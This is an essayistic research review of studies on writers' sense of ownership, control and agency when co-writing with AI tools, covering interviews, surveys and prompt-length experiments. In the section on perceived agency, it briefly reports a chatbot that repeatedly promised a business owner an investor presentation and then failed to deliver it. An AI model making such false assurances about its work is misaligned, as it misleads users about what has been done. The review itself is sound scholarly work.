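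A fixed sequence of questions will suit experts badly if they gain less from guidance than novices do but dislike it at least as much. A recruiter who has written hundreds of cover letters may already know which facts matter, while a school leaver may need to be told to include dates of employment. El Alaoui and colleagues suggest letting users choose how detailed the questions are. That would help confident writers more than a skip command, which still makes them listen to each question they skip.

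## What people say in interviews about who was in charge

When people say in interviews that an AI took over their work, they usually mean that it interrupted them, steered them, left them with only editing to do, or replaced their voice. Complaints about interruption and steering are mainly about the process, while complaints about a replaced voice are about the product. Complaints about being left with only editing are about both.

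### Five sets of interviews

Carrera and colleagues had 18 writers, half of them professionals, each use one of three writing tools for 15 minutes, and then interviewed them. Wordsworth was a chatbot with a robot icon. Autowrite had menus and sliders for settings such as tone and verbosity, though these had no effect on the text. Magic Quill had a single button surrounded by sparkles. All three worked in practically the same way, using GPT-3.5 to add about 100 words to the end of the story.

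Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, interviewed 19 professional writers who each wrote two passages of about 200 words with GPT-4. The writers pressed a key when they wanted suggestions for the next sentence. For one passage, the researchers gave the model a sample of the writer's own work to imitate.

In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants used a similar tool to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Half watched a video on how to use the tool, and half watched a longer one that also explained how it worked. The researchers planted a language mistake in two of every five suggestions to see whether people would catch the mistakes, and interviewed everyone afterwards.

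In the *PeerPen* study, 15 people thought aloud while replying to four or five real posts from online mental health communities. They could press "Generate" for a complete draft or "Improve" for small suggested changes to the text already in the box, whether they or the AI had written it. They could accept or ignore each change.

In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) asked 15 writers who had all used ChatGPT about their own practice, rather than testing a tool. The writers included novelists, academics and a poet.

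These studies included 115 people in total, enough to learn a lot about what the feeling consists of but not to estimate how common it is. Carrera and colleagues found participants partly through the first author's literary friends and contacts, and Hwang and colleagues found theirs on a website for freelancers. Several online communities refused to let the *PeerPen* researchers recruit there, and some members criticised the idea of using AI for such replies. The people who object most strongly to AI writing are therefore probably missing.

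### Interrupted

Two *PeerPen* users found the suggestions slow enough to interrupt their writing. The suggestions were also long and repetitive.

A novelist interviewed by Reza and colleagues gets so absorbed in writing fiction that even the computer's desktop is a distraction, but while editing is happy to hear suggestions from anyone, including an AI. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) describes a one-week trial of an assistant that offered help without being asked. Writers similarly felt the timing was good when the help matched what they were trying to do at that moment. Software may struggle to judge this, because a writer who has stopped typing could be stuck or happily thinking.

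Suggestions can also help writers keep up their momentum, which some of the professionals in the study by Hwang and colleagues valued most about AI. They asked for a sentence when they felt their concentration slipping. Unlike the people who complained of interruptions, they had chosen when to get a suggestion.

This complaint is only about the process. A novelist who loses her train of thought because of a pop-up will be annoyed but will still say the chapter is hers.

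### Steered

Fear of being steered also comes up outside writing. *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026) studied people who conducted interviews with live help from an AI tool called ProbeAssist. One worried that the AI could "dictate" the conversation. Another complained that it stopped her from departing from the prepared questions to follow up on what the interviewee was saying, and a third was always paying attention to the AI. But handing over some of the routine work could also give interviewers more control over the interview as a whole.

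People can feel steered even when they are free to reject everything the AI offers. A *PeerPen* user wanted to mark the sentences that needed work, instead of pressing a button after which "it chooses for you what to change". He could reject each change, but he couldn't choose where the AI looked for problems.

More detailed instructions would solve that problem, but they do not suit everyone. One novelist in the study by Carrera and colleagues, who writes by improvising, kept thinking that he would not have taken the story where the AI took it, but he did not want to spell out his intentions. Another uses drafting to let his subconscious surprise him, and large blocks of AI text got in the way. Writers like these would have to do more of the planning they are trying to avoid in order to direct the AI.

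People also seem to notice steering mainly when they disagree with its direction. The participants in *Reactive Writers* wrote with an AI that favoured one side of an issue. Those who agreed with it were very positive, and one said they "loved" it. One unhappy participant felt that it did not reflect their opinions. Several acknowledged that accepting suggestions had moved their text in a direction they had not intended, but they still felt in control. The number of complaints about steering may therefore reflect how often people disagree with an AI more than how much it influences them.

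A complaint about steering is about the process, because it concerns who sets the direction. It is also about the product if the finished text argues for something the writer does not believe.

### Reduced to editing

The two *PeerPen* users who felt they were cleaning up the AI's text objected to that role, although the "Improve" button would have let them start with their own words. The researchers conclude from a few such remarks that who writes first matters more than how much of the text each writes. This is plausible, but they did not compare people who wrote first with people who wrote second.

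Other people edit AI text and still feel in charge. One writer who used Wordsworth told Carrera and colleagues that she was "obviously still in control" because she had deleted some of its sentences. Most of the professionals interviewed by Hwang and colleagues considered a text authentic as long as they had contributed more than the AI. They judged contributions by "content gatekeeping", one writer's term for deciding what to include, rather than by word count.

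The same activity feels like control to some people and like cleaning up to others, possibly because only some of them already know what they want to say. Nearly all the writers in the study by Hwang and colleagues said they seldom start without some vision of the piece, and several worried that a writer without one would be easier for the AI to influence. A writer with a plan can reject a sentence that does not fit it, but someone who presses "Generate" because she cannot think how to answer a distressed stranger has much less to compare the draft with and may do little more than correct its spelling.

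Effort also matters to felt authorship. A poet told Carrera and colleagues that he would need to feel he had "sweated it out" before he could say he had made a text, and he wondered whether this was a kind of Calvinism.

People who complain of being reduced to editing object both that they no longer do the writing and that the text is largely someone else's.

### Voice replaced

One *PeerPen* user said the generated replies did not match their voice or what they would say to someone in that situation. But when asked whether "Improve" had kept their tone and style, users gave an average rating of 4.22 out of 5 across 54 replies, though individual ratings covered the whole scale.

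Voice also includes the writer's own experience. Two *PeerPen* users said they would normally draw on their own experiences to relate to someone who was struggling. The AI could write that many people feel this way, but not truthfully that it had felt the same.

Most of the writers Hwang and colleagues interviewed tied authenticity to themselves, not only to how the text sounded. They talked about their experiences, whether they cared about the subject, and whether they could justify putting their name to the work. One poet had ghostwritten articles on subjects "for which I lacked feeling" and had been aware of being inauthentic. So even without AI, a person can write every word of a text and still feel that it isn't really theirs.

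Imitating a writer's style can at best solve part of this problem. Most of the writers preferred the version of the tool that had seen a sample of their work. It felt more like collaboration, while the generic version made them feel like supervisors who had to keep the style consistent. But many also believed they had contributed more with the generic version, because they had to revise its suggestions more. Some worried that suggestions in their own style would be easier to accept and so would give the AI more influence, especially over beginners who had not yet found a voice.

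The logs did not confirm that worry. Writers asked for suggestions about equally often with both versions and accepted a similar share. But with only 19 writers, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Individuals also varied a lot, and one accepted 71 per cent of the personalised suggestions and 20 per cent of the generic ones.

Some people would feel worse if an AI imitated them better. A screenwriter interviewed by Reza and colleagues expected to feel "a little violated" by an AI trained to copy the screenwriter's style. This objection would apply even if the imitation were perfect, so it is not really about the text the AI produces.

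Readers may not share the writer's sense of loss. Hwang and colleagues showed 30 keen readers passages that six of the writers had produced alone and with each version of the tool. The readers liked all three kinds about equally and could not reliably pick out the AI's contributions, although they rated the unaided passages as more likely to be human work. After learning which passage the writer had produced alone, they judged that the AI-assisted ones preserved the writer's voice at least moderately well. These readers did not know the writers, though, and a writer's longtime editor might notice what was missing.

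### People who felt fully in control

Most participants in *From Use to Oversight* felt strongly in control of their cover letters. They said they could ask for suggestions whenever they wanted, reject all of them, and delete any they regretted accepting. The tool never pushed them to use it. Its suggestions were shorter than a paragraph, so people still had to write much of the letter themselves. One participant contrasted this with ChatGPT, which "just writes the whole thing". A few lost some control when they ran out of ideas or time and kept asking for more suggestions.

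Two of the writers Reza and colleagues interviewed felt just as secure, for different reasons. A hobbyist who writes fantasy said that asking a chatbot for help did not mean giving it the final say. An essayist reported "a total sense of ownership" because the AI's prose was not good enough to trust. The essayist found something to object to in every paragraph, so read the AI's output like comments from a friend and never felt that it had crept into the work.

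*From Use to Oversight* concludes from these interviews that a tool's features shape users' sense of control more than their understanding of how it works does. The experiment supports the claim about understanding, since the longer video made no detectable difference to how much control or ownership people felt. The claim about features rests on what participants said, because everyone used the same features. Testing it would have required removing some of them, for example by giving half the participants suggestions they had not asked for.

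What people say about the sources of their control can also be wrong, as Autowrite's sliders showed. Carrera and colleagues distinguish three kinds of control that their participants described:

- Explicit control comes from buttons, settings and instructions.
- Implicit control comes from the writer's own text, which influences how the AI continues it.
- Control through one's own writing process comes from working as usual, for example by cutting and rewriting the AI's text along with everything else.

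An AI consultant who used Autowrite said that changing its settings gave her more control over her work and made her more confident. The settings did nothing, though changing them may have made her more confident. Another user turned down the verbosity and creativity halfway through and noticed that little changed. In all three tools, writers could influence the AI's text only by choosing when to ask for it and through the story already on the page. Only five of the 18 writers mentioned that the story influenced the AI's text.

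One novelist's comparison fits the sliders well. As he told it, people avoided a 1950s pancake mix that needed only water because using it felt like cheating. The makers then told customers to add an egg, which the mix didn't need, and adding it was enough to make the pancakes feel homemade.

People's descriptions of how carefully they worked deserve similar caution. Everyone in *From Use to Oversight* noticed that the tool made mistakes, and many described correcting or avoiding faulty suggestions. No one described leaving a mistake in, but judging by the logs, some people seem to have done so. Those who had learned how the tool worked felt no less in control than the others, though they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters and their finished letters contained more errors.

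### Ideas in one genre, wording in another

*Fabula* (2026), a large study in which writers used an AI storytelling tool, confirmed that writers commonly want to keep creative control. Reza and colleagues found that people want to keep control of whatever they see as their main contribution and are more willing to hand over the rest. In academic writing and other non-fiction, that contribution is usually the ideas, so writers want to do the planning themselves and will accept help with wording. In fiction it is more often the style, so writers welcome help with sentences less than help with a setting or a writing prompt.

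The novelist who dislikes interruptions gave both answers, depending on the genre. In fiction, the novelist said, their ideas often seem to be "out in the ether" already, and the sentences set the work apart. But research papers follow such rigid conventions that the novelist would happily delegate most of the writing-up. Since one person can feel both ways, differences between novelists and academics as people can't be the only explanation for the difference between genres.

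Genre explains only part of why people differ. For *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed students only about academic writing, and the students still disagreed about what mattered. One didn't think it mattered who had chosen the words as long as the text was reliable. Another insisted on writing the interpretation themselves, because that was where "my personality and identity get into the text". A third, who had worked as a writer, would be ashamed to call themselves one after letting AI do the writing.

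Experience may also affect what people base their sense of ownership on. Carrera and colleagues found that professionals tended to base it on style and non-professionals on ideas, even though all of them were writing stories. They also suggest that a chatbot makes people think more about ideas than a tool with sliders does, but the evidence is thin. Of the four people they cite, three were non-professionals, who tended to emphasise ideas anyway, and one of those three had used Autowrite, not the chatbot.

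Which parts of the writing people keep for themselves also depends on how much the text matters to them and how much time they have. One writer told Reza and colleagues that they would give an AI "almost all the work" on an unimportant email, but on an important project would treat it as an editor whose changes they could refuse. Another saw the irony in letting Gmail write "Yours sincerely" but was happy to do it. The novelist uses ChatGPT to turn messy bullet points into letters, but would not let it write the sentences of a novel.

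## Surveys of people's own work with AI

In most of the experiments, participants wrote on assigned topics. Surveys can ask about work people took on for their own reasons, from a graphic novel to a refund claim. In August 2026, Wei and colleagues collected such cases in pairs, with one task that felt like the person's own and one that didn't. Of the 117 people who began their survey, 52 finished it.

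Wei and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, Instagram, university mailing lists and their own professional networks. About 80 per cent of respondents were white, two-thirds were 45 or older, and more than half paid for AI themselves. The survey is therefore much better evidence of why people disown work than of how often they do.

### In the loop but not in charge

Respondents tended to disown results they had only approved. One wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." This respondent disowned the result because they had not directed the work. However, the survey's introduction had already prompted people to think about who shaped the task, which may have influenced their answers.

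An artisan described using AI twice to diagnose a problem with a car. The diagnosis felt like the artisan's own after steering the search, but not after simply receiving the answer. Most other pairs of tasks are harder to interpret because the tasks were less alike. A retiree felt authorship of a plan for an overseas trip, worked out through a long exchange with the AI, but not of the identification of a bird from a photo. The trip probably also matters more to most people than the name of a bird, which could explain some of the difference.

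People can also feel less ownership of their work when someone else uses AI. One respondent grew less proud of a joint project after seeing students rely on AI more and more as the deadline approached.

In writing tasks, people often felt that text wasn't theirs because of its voice, and one called AI emails "very vanilla". Respondents who had given the AI samples of their work or detailed instructions about tone said this preserved their sense of ownership, though one still felt the result lacked their own point of view.

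Bad AI output sometimes strengthened people's sense of ownership. One person felt more ownership "because AI failed so horribly", which showed them what they did not want. A student who had debugged software with Claude felt they had played a part because Claude had been just as confused as they were. If this is common, better models will remove one reason people feel that AI-assisted work is theirs.

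### Work people could not have done alone

Wei and colleagues found that, perhaps surprisingly, people were less likely to be sure they could have done a task without AI when they felt ownership of it. Asked whether they would have been able to do the task without AI, 42 per cent answered "definitely yes" for the task they owned, compared with 63 per cent for the one they disowned. Fewer than 60 people described each kind of task, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 39 percentage points.

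The most likely explanation is that people use AI for two different purposes. They delegate chores such as formatting and routine emails, which they could easily do but never wanted to. They also use it for projects they have wanted to do for years but lack the skills for. A technology executive used AI to turn their own novels into graphic novels and felt as though they had hired a human artist. The same person did not see a refund that an AI agent had negotiated with Amazon as their own doing.

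Needing AI to make something does not by itself create a sense of ownership. An IT analyst could not have made a 3-D audio environment or an adventure game about personal issues without AI. The analyst felt ownership of the audio environment but not of the game, which they had deliberately built with as little involvement as possible.

The executive wrote the graphic novels and handed over only the drawing, which may explain why they seem to contradict the essay experiments, in which an AI draft greatly reduced ownership. Reza and colleagues found in their interviews that people guard whatever they see as their main contribution. Essay writers can also imagine the sentences they would have written themselves, whereas someone who cannot draw has no version of their own for the AI's picture to displace. This second explanation is a guess, but researchers could test it by giving the same AI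 illustrations to authors who can draw and authors who cannot.

People seem to need to understand a result to feel that it is theirs. One respondent understood so little of an AI-written codebase that they did not consider it their work or feel responsible for fixing it. Another could not judge an answer on an unfamiliar topic and so would not call it "mine". Wei and colleagues ask whether people can own work beyond their skills mainly when they are good at evaluating it, as an art critic may be without being able to paint. That would fit these cases well. A novelist who cannot draw can still see that the heroine looks too old, but the respondent with the codebase could not tell good code from bad.

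### Telling other people about the AI

Respondents were mostly proud of work they felt was their own and had mixed feelings about work they felt was not. They were about equally willing to tell others about the AI in both cases, although 10 per cent were uncomfortable doing so for work that did not feel like theirs. Pride and comfort with disclosure were only loosely related. These figures are rough because a single question asked about both pride and disclosure, and Wei and colleagues sorted the answers by keyword.

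People who had contributed little to a result would readily say so, to avoid taking too much credit. Others valued their work but feared that the words "AI-generated" would make people think they had done nothing, so they preferred to explain exactly how they had used AI. Reporting that AI failed can also carry stigma. One lecturer would not tell colleagues about a failed AI experiment because those colleagues were "in love with AI".

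The authorship people declare depends heavily on their audience. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, people did not disclose AI's role in text they did not feel they had written. Wei and colleagues' respondents also kept quiet about using AI in work they considered their own.

Anthropic (2025), which makes Claude, had an AI interviewer question 1,250 professionals about their work for 10 to 15 minutes each. Among the 1,000 from the general workforce, 69 per cent mentioned the stigma of using AI. One fact-checker stayed silent when a colleague said they hated AI. Computing students interviewed for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) mostly hid their AI use from classmates and instructors, and one switched browser tabs when near a professor. Eight of the 19 students were comfortable telling certain people, such as close friends or students who already used AI openly.

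These fears have some basis. In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on an AI's recommendations when an evaluator would see how often they had followed them, and they performed worse. When returning workers later acted as evaluators, they penalised a person slightly more for following three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer.

People sometimes keep quiet about using AI for reasons other than shame. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed freelancers and found that they most commonly disclosed AI use only when a client asked. Nearly two-thirds believed that clients could usually detect it. Clients were much less sure, and they wanted freelancers to tell them without being asked. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a software engineer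 explained not discussing AI with colleagues by comparing it to key presses, which nobody would consult a colleague about.

Guilt about using AI may be a better predictor of disclosure than a sense of ownership is. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites research in which students who felt guiltier about using AI were less willing to report it.

### Works that contain less love

Wei and colleagues' survey covered only tasks that involved AI, so it can't be used to compare how people feel about AI-assisted work and work they did alone. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) made that comparison in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, which reports three studies at the University of Essex. The 651 participants, who all used AI at least twice a week, each recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, in random order, and rated both.

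The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, with the unaided work first and the AI-assisted work second.

| Measure | Study 1 (201 people, US) | Study 2 (250 people, UK) | Study 3 (200 people, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt authentic while making it | 6.14 / 4.95 | 6.21 / 4.97 | 6.15 / 5.30 |
| The work reflects who I am | 5.77 / 4.45 | 5.43 / 4.15 | Not measured |
| The work contains love | Not measured | 5.60 / 3.92 | 5.81 / 4.69 |
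| Positive emotions | 5.49 / 4.56 | 5.47 / 4.56 | Not measured |
| Effort | Not measured | 5.39 / 3.86 | 5.79 / 4.33 |

Each row summarises several questions. The love score, for example, averages three items, including "It contains love". The widest gap, 5.60 against 3.92, comes from the 250 people in Study 2, the only preregistered study.

None of the scales directly measures psychological ownership or sense of agency. The questions about whether a work reflects its maker come closest to what Polimetla and colleagues call embodiment, one of their nine dimensions of ownership. AI-assisted works scored above the midpoint of 4 on authenticity and on reflecting the maker, so people had not disowned them all. In Study 2, people reported more guilt, shame and disgust about AI-assisted work, but each averaged below 2 out of 7.

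Carson and colleagues tested whether love explained the gap in authenticity. In Study 2, AI-assisted work scored 1.24 points lower on authenticity, and the difference in love accounted for 0.68 points of that gap, or about 55 per cent. When the analysis also included effort, quality, uniqueness and expensiveness, love still accounted for 0.51 points and effort for only 0.16. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for effort. This agrees with the writing experiments, in which people felt less ownership even when their workload hardly changed.

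But people's ratings of how much love their work contains and how authentic they felt while making it may both reflect how much they cared about it. Study 3 was therefore designed to change how much love people saw in their work. Half the participants read about the passion that goes into creative work and described what they had felt passionate about in their unaided work. The other half read that such work can be routine and described the parts they had felt indifferent to. Love ratings averaged 5.97 in the first group and 5.64 in the second, but the difference was not reliable. Authenticity ratings were almost identical in the two groups.

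Love for something one has made alone may be too persistent for a short exercise to shift, as Carson and colleagues suggest, but the exercise was also too weak to test the theory. In Study 3, each extra point of love was associated with about half a point more authenticity. Even if love causes authenticity, a 0.33-point difference in love would change authenticity by only about 0.17 points, too little to detect with groups of about 100 people. The mediation result is therefore still correlational.

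The two kinds of work also differed in ways other than the use of AI. In Study 2, 59 people chose a craft, hobby or DIY project as their unaided work, but only 25 chose one as their AI-assisted work. Someone who compares a jumper she knitted for her nephew with a slogan she used AI to write for a client would probably find more love in the jumper even if she had written the slogan alone. The gap in love was also larger when people had thought about their unaided work first.

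Among the AI-assisted works in Study 2, people felt only slightly less authentic when AI had played a more central part. The correlation was −0.13, which explains less than 2 per cent of the variation in authenticity. Carson and colleagues infer that any degree of AI use seems to reduce authenticity. That goes too far, because the study didn't assign the amount of AI help, and people may hand over most of the work when a project means little to them. Dhillon and colleagues did vary the amount of help, and writers felt less ownership when the suggestions were larger.

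### Feeling more capable in life

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, July 2026), daily chatbot users commonly felt that AI had increased their power to shape their own lives, which appears to be the opposite of a loss of felt authorship. The researchers work at Google, its unit Jigsaw and the consultancy Gemic. Google funded the study and sells a chatbot, although 40 of the 51 participants mainly used ChatGPT.

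The participants lived in New York, Berlin and Singapore. In spring 2025 they recorded short videos about three noteworthy experiences with AI, good or bad. Researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work, often looking through their recent AI chats together. In each city, four participants also brought a friend or relative to a joint interview, which could reveal habits the participant had not mentioned.

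Beacock and colleagues sorted the gains people described into five dimensions:

- Instrumental agency is the ability to get tasks done. One man fixed a door after ChatGPT recognised a part from his photo.
- Cognitive agency is the ability to think clearly, for example by using a chatbot to organise one's thoughts on philosophy.
- Affective agency is the ability to understand and manage emotions. One woman said AI helped her reach clarity when she was angry.
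- Relational agency is the ability to deal with other people. An employee in Singapore felt that male colleagues respected her more once AI had improved how she communicated.
- Structural agency is the ability to deal with institutions. A parent learned enough about autism to judge whether the clinicians helping their son knew their job.

People reported fewer structural gains than other kinds. Some participants reported no gain. One young man in Singapore said his upbringing had already given him a sense of control over his life, and he used AI only to look things up. People with unpredictable lives reported the largest gains.

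The participants were describing a broad feeling of being capable, which Beacock and colleagues distinguish from sense of agency. Rhonda (a pseudonym), a business owner, had very little control when a chatbot repeatedly promised her an investor presentation and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to deliver it, so she had to make it herself. Yet she believed AI had raised her from 60 per cent of her potential to over 80 per cent, and she kept using it.

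Anthropic's much larger set of interviews with Claude users shows similar optimism. According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, 81 per cent of respondents said AI had already taken a concrete step towards what they wanted from it. But those who valued AI for learning were three times as likely as others to worry about their minds deteriorating. One of Beacock and colleagues' participants had the same mixed feelings. AI helped him analyse data at work, but he had caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum.

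### Less authorship of the letter, more control over the career

The Essex and Google findings are compatible, because a person can feel less control over a single piece of work and still feel more able to act in life. Suppose the applicant has a chatbot write all her cover letters and now applies for ten jobs a week instead of two. She may feel no connection to the letters but feel that she could change careers. She would give low ratings in the Essex studies and report a gain to Beacock and colleagues.

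One of Wei and colleagues' respondents, a specialist in clinical informatics, came close to this invented case. This person used AI to decide which jobs to target in a career change and felt that the result was theirs because the AI had revealed patterns in their own experience and choices. But they disowned a LinkedIn post made with AI, which they could definitely have written alone.

The studies also use different comparisons. Carson and colleagues compared AI-assisted work with something the person had made without AI. Someone who cannot draw could make a graphic novel only with AI, and might have no equally ambitious unaided work to compare it with. Beacock and colleagues' participants compared their lives with AI to what they remembered or imagined of life without it. That comparison includes everything AI made possible for them, but nobody can check whether, for example, an employee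 who credits AI with her promotion would have earned it anyway.

Feeling capable may also not last. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains could be illusory, or could reflect greater confidence without any new skill. If the applicant loses the ability to write about herself, she may feel powerful only until an interviewer asks her to explain her letter. One participant, Lila, kept revising work emails with ChatGPT, scolded herself for the wasted time and came to believe that whatever it produced was better than her own writing. Neither study measured both feelings in the same people, so it is unknown how often they diverge.

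### Which work people remember

In all three studies, people chose which experiences to report, and not at random. Wei and colleagues' respondents had used AI for a median of nine of 17 listed kinds of task in the previous month. Almost all had used it to learn about a topic or look something up, but only a few of the tasks they described involved either. They chose recent or striking tasks and ones with a clear result, such as a text or a program.

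People can also misremember what they contributed. In *The AI Memory Gap*, 184 people came up with ideas and expanded each into a sentence, with a chatbot's help for the ideas, the sentences, both or neither. A week later they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from. When the chatbot had helped with the idea and the person had written the sentence alone, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95 per cent lower than for work done entirely alone. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so if people were right 90 per cent of the time about unaided work, for example, a 95 per cent drop in the odds would leave them right 31 per cent of the time.

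Mixed work is the hardest to judge in surveys, although it is probably the most interesting. In Carson and colleagues' survey, a person who had the AI suggest a plot and then wrote the story alone might report the story as unaided. More likely, people asked for one work made with AI and one made without it avoid such cases and pick, say, a logo that clearly wasn't theirs and a poem that clearly was, which would widen the gap between the two. In Wei and colleagues' survey, someone who has forgotten that an idea came from the AI may sincerely say that they led the work.

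Anthropic found a further hint that people overestimate how collaborative their AI use is. In its interviews with professionals, 65 per cent said AI's main role was to work with them rather than do tasks for them. In a separate analysis of conversations with Claude, only 47 per cent of tasks fitted that description. Faulty memory is only one possible reason for the gap, because the two samples contained different people and users may revise the output after the chat ends. All 125 creative professionals interviewed wanted to stay in control of their work, but many admitted that the AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist described the work as 60 per cent AI and 40 per cent their own ideas.

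Beacock and colleagues relied less on distant memories, because their participants kept diaries and often had their chats open during the interview. But they asked for noteworthy experiences, and they recruited daily users, so the study would have missed people who had felt managed by a chatbot and stopped using it. Researchers could reduce these biases by asking about a few conversations chosen at random from each person's chat history, and by including people who have since stopped using AI.

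## Design changes to who starts, how much is offered and whose voice it uses

To help the job applicant feel that her cover letter is hers, a designer could make the AI tool require more input from her before it writes, wait until she asks for help, offer a sentence instead of a letter, imitate her style, or comment on her draft without adding to it. Researchers have built tools that do each of these things, but they have tested some much better than others.

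### Longer prompts

Longer prompts should help with all three routes to psychological ownership. Compared with someone who asks only for "a story about a dog", a user who describes the girl who wants the dog, the grandmother who keeps saying no and the surprise at Christmas has put in more effort, has more control over the story and knows most of it before reading it.

*Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024) tested this with 31 people, who each produced four stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns. They wrote one story alone. For each of the other three, they wrote a prompt of a required length, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the story. They could not revise a prompt after submitting it or edit the resulting story.

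| What people wrote | Average words written | Ownership (1–7) | Similarity to the final story (0–1) | Mental demand (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A three-word prompt | 3 | 1.80 | 0.27 | 1.61 |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 67 | 3.90 | 0.43 | 2.68 |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 160 | 4.57 | 0.59 | 3.90 |
| The story itself | 171 | 6.29 | 1.00 | 4.10 |

Ownership rose by 2.1 points as prompts went from three words to 67, but by only 0.7 over the next 93 words. In a follow-up with 34 new people, lengthening prompts further made no difference. Ownership averaged 4.69 for prompts of 150 to 200 words, 4.70 when the minimum was 175 words, and 4.54 for prompts of 200 to 250 words. Stories people wrote alone averaged 6.19. The benefit seems to level off once a prompt is 75 to 100 per cent as long as the story.

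At that point, the AI saves hardly any work. In the first experiment, people spent 8.4 minutes on the longest prompts and 9.5 on writing a whole story, and found the two about equally demanding. An applicant who needs a 200-word letter might as well write it as type a 200-word prompt. Prompts of 50 to 100 words were a better compromise, since they took less than four minutes and closed nearly half of the gap in felt authorship between a three-word prompt and unaided writing.

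Of the 62 prompts that had to be at least 50 or 150 words long, 25 contained only plot and read like partly finished stories, and another 33 mixed plot with instructions. Yet the stories the AI wrote from these prompts felt much less like the writers' own than stories they had written themselves. In the experiments on pasting and revising, people who wrote a draft and then had AI refine it lost far less of their sense of authorship. A likely reason is that they could keep their own sentences and choose what to change, whereas Joshi and Vogel's participants got back a complete story in the AI's words. In ordinary use, people usually send several prompts and edit the result, so they may be able to feel more authorship than these participants did.

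### Making short prompts inconvenient

Few people write such long prompts by choice. In a third experiment, with 156 people, those with an ordinary submit button wrote prompts averaging 35 words. Joshi and Vogel made other participants hold the button down to submit, for less time the closer their prompt came to 150 words. When the maximum delay was 20 seconds, someone with a 15-word prompt had to hold the button for 18 seconds. This is an example of friction, effort or delay that designers add on purpose to make users think or contribute more.

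The 20-second delay raised the average prompt length to 77 words, and a 60-second delay had no further effect. The average is misleading because people tended to write either fewer than 50 words or more than 150. Some decided that holding down a button was much easier than writing. The experiment did not measure ownership, so it showed only that a delay leads some people to write longer prompts.

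Joshi and Vogel (2026) filled that gap in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*. Twenty-nine people wrote one prompt each with an ordinary button, the hold-down button and a slider that they had to drag up and down until a gauge was full. Writing more words also filled the gauge, so a 15-word prompt required 203 slider movements and a 150-word prompt required none.

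Median ownership rose from 28 out of 100 with the ordinary button to 41 with the hold-down button and 48 with the slider. Longer prompts can't fully explain the increase. The median prompt grew only from 15 words to 35 with the hold-down button and 49 with the slider, and with each device more than half of the participants submitted exactly as many words as on their first attempt. Across all the stories, ownership correlated only weakly with prompt length (0.28) and more strongly with mental demand (0.50).

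The slider's effect is odd because dragging it contributes nothing to a story. One participant felt a slightly deeper connection because "I sort of had to work for it". If effort explains the effect, the slider raises the rating without making the story any more the writer's. The order of the tasks may also explain part of the increase. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so they were more practised when they used the other two and may have become more engaged in storytelling.

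Effort and frustration also rose, although median frustration stayed at or below 10 out of 100. The questionnaire had no question about whether people felt in control. It should have included one, because someone who has to pump a slider 200 times before submitting a sentence has good reason to feel controlled. Joshi and Vogel suggest that people might turn on this kind of friction themselves, as some already do with apps that lock their phones. That would probably make it less irritating, but also limit it to people who already want to write more.

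In a further experiment with 30 people, whenever the writer paused for a second, the prompt box also displayed questions from an AI, such as how the characters' relationship affected the story. With the hold-down button or the slider, the median prompt grew to more than 150 words. Ownership was not reliably higher than in the previous experiment, which had no questions. The small groups could have hidden a moderate gain, but if length were what mattered, 100 extra words should have raised ownership noticeably. Perhaps ownership had already levelled off, or details that people add in answer to an AI's questions increase ownership less than details they think of themselves.

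There is therefore a good case for somewhat longer prompts, at least compared with prompts of a few words, but a much weaker one for forcing people to write them.

### Help on request, one sentence at a time

Zhang and colleagues recommend five design patterns for preserving authorship, all of which they built into their editor. They argue, for example, that unrequested suggestions can make writers feel "managed rather than supported", and that long ones reduce writers to approving text. Their experiment tested some of these ideas much more thoroughly than others.

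| Pattern | What the editor did | Did the experiment vary it? |
|---|---|---|
| Start on demand | Offered text only after the writer pressed a button | No |
| Keep suggestions small | Offered one sentence of fewer than 20 words | No |
| Match the writer's voice | Followed a summary of the writer's style | Yes, between two groups |
| Use a persona as a coach | Presented the AI as "Emma", a style and tone coach | Only together with the type of text |
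| Mark AI text at the moment of decision | Showed each suggestion in grey until the writer accepted it | No |

Ownership still fell by about 0.85 points for the cover letter and 1.0 for the proposal, despite the button, the short suggestions and the grey text. The short suggestions supplied nearly a third of the words in the finished texts. Writers made roughly half as many edits as they did in the email.

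Zhang and colleagues note that ownership fell but did not vanish, and they consider this consistent with the patterns having helped. It is equally consistent with the patterns having had no effect. In Joshi and Vogel's study, people who wrote a prompt of 50 to 100 words and received a whole story also kept some ownership, although the tool offered neither small suggestions nor a choice about accepting them. Only a comparison with an editor that lacks a pattern can show what that pattern contributes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they present the patterns as guidance for designers without claiming to have proven the effect of each feature.

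The claim that the button keeps writers from feeling managed is the least tested. No version of the editor showed suggestions unprompted, so nobody experienced the problem the button was supposed to prevent. The questionnaire would probably have missed it too, because none of the ownership items measured control. A proper test would let half the writers request sentences with a button, show the other half the same sentences whenever they paused, and then ask both groups who had been leading.

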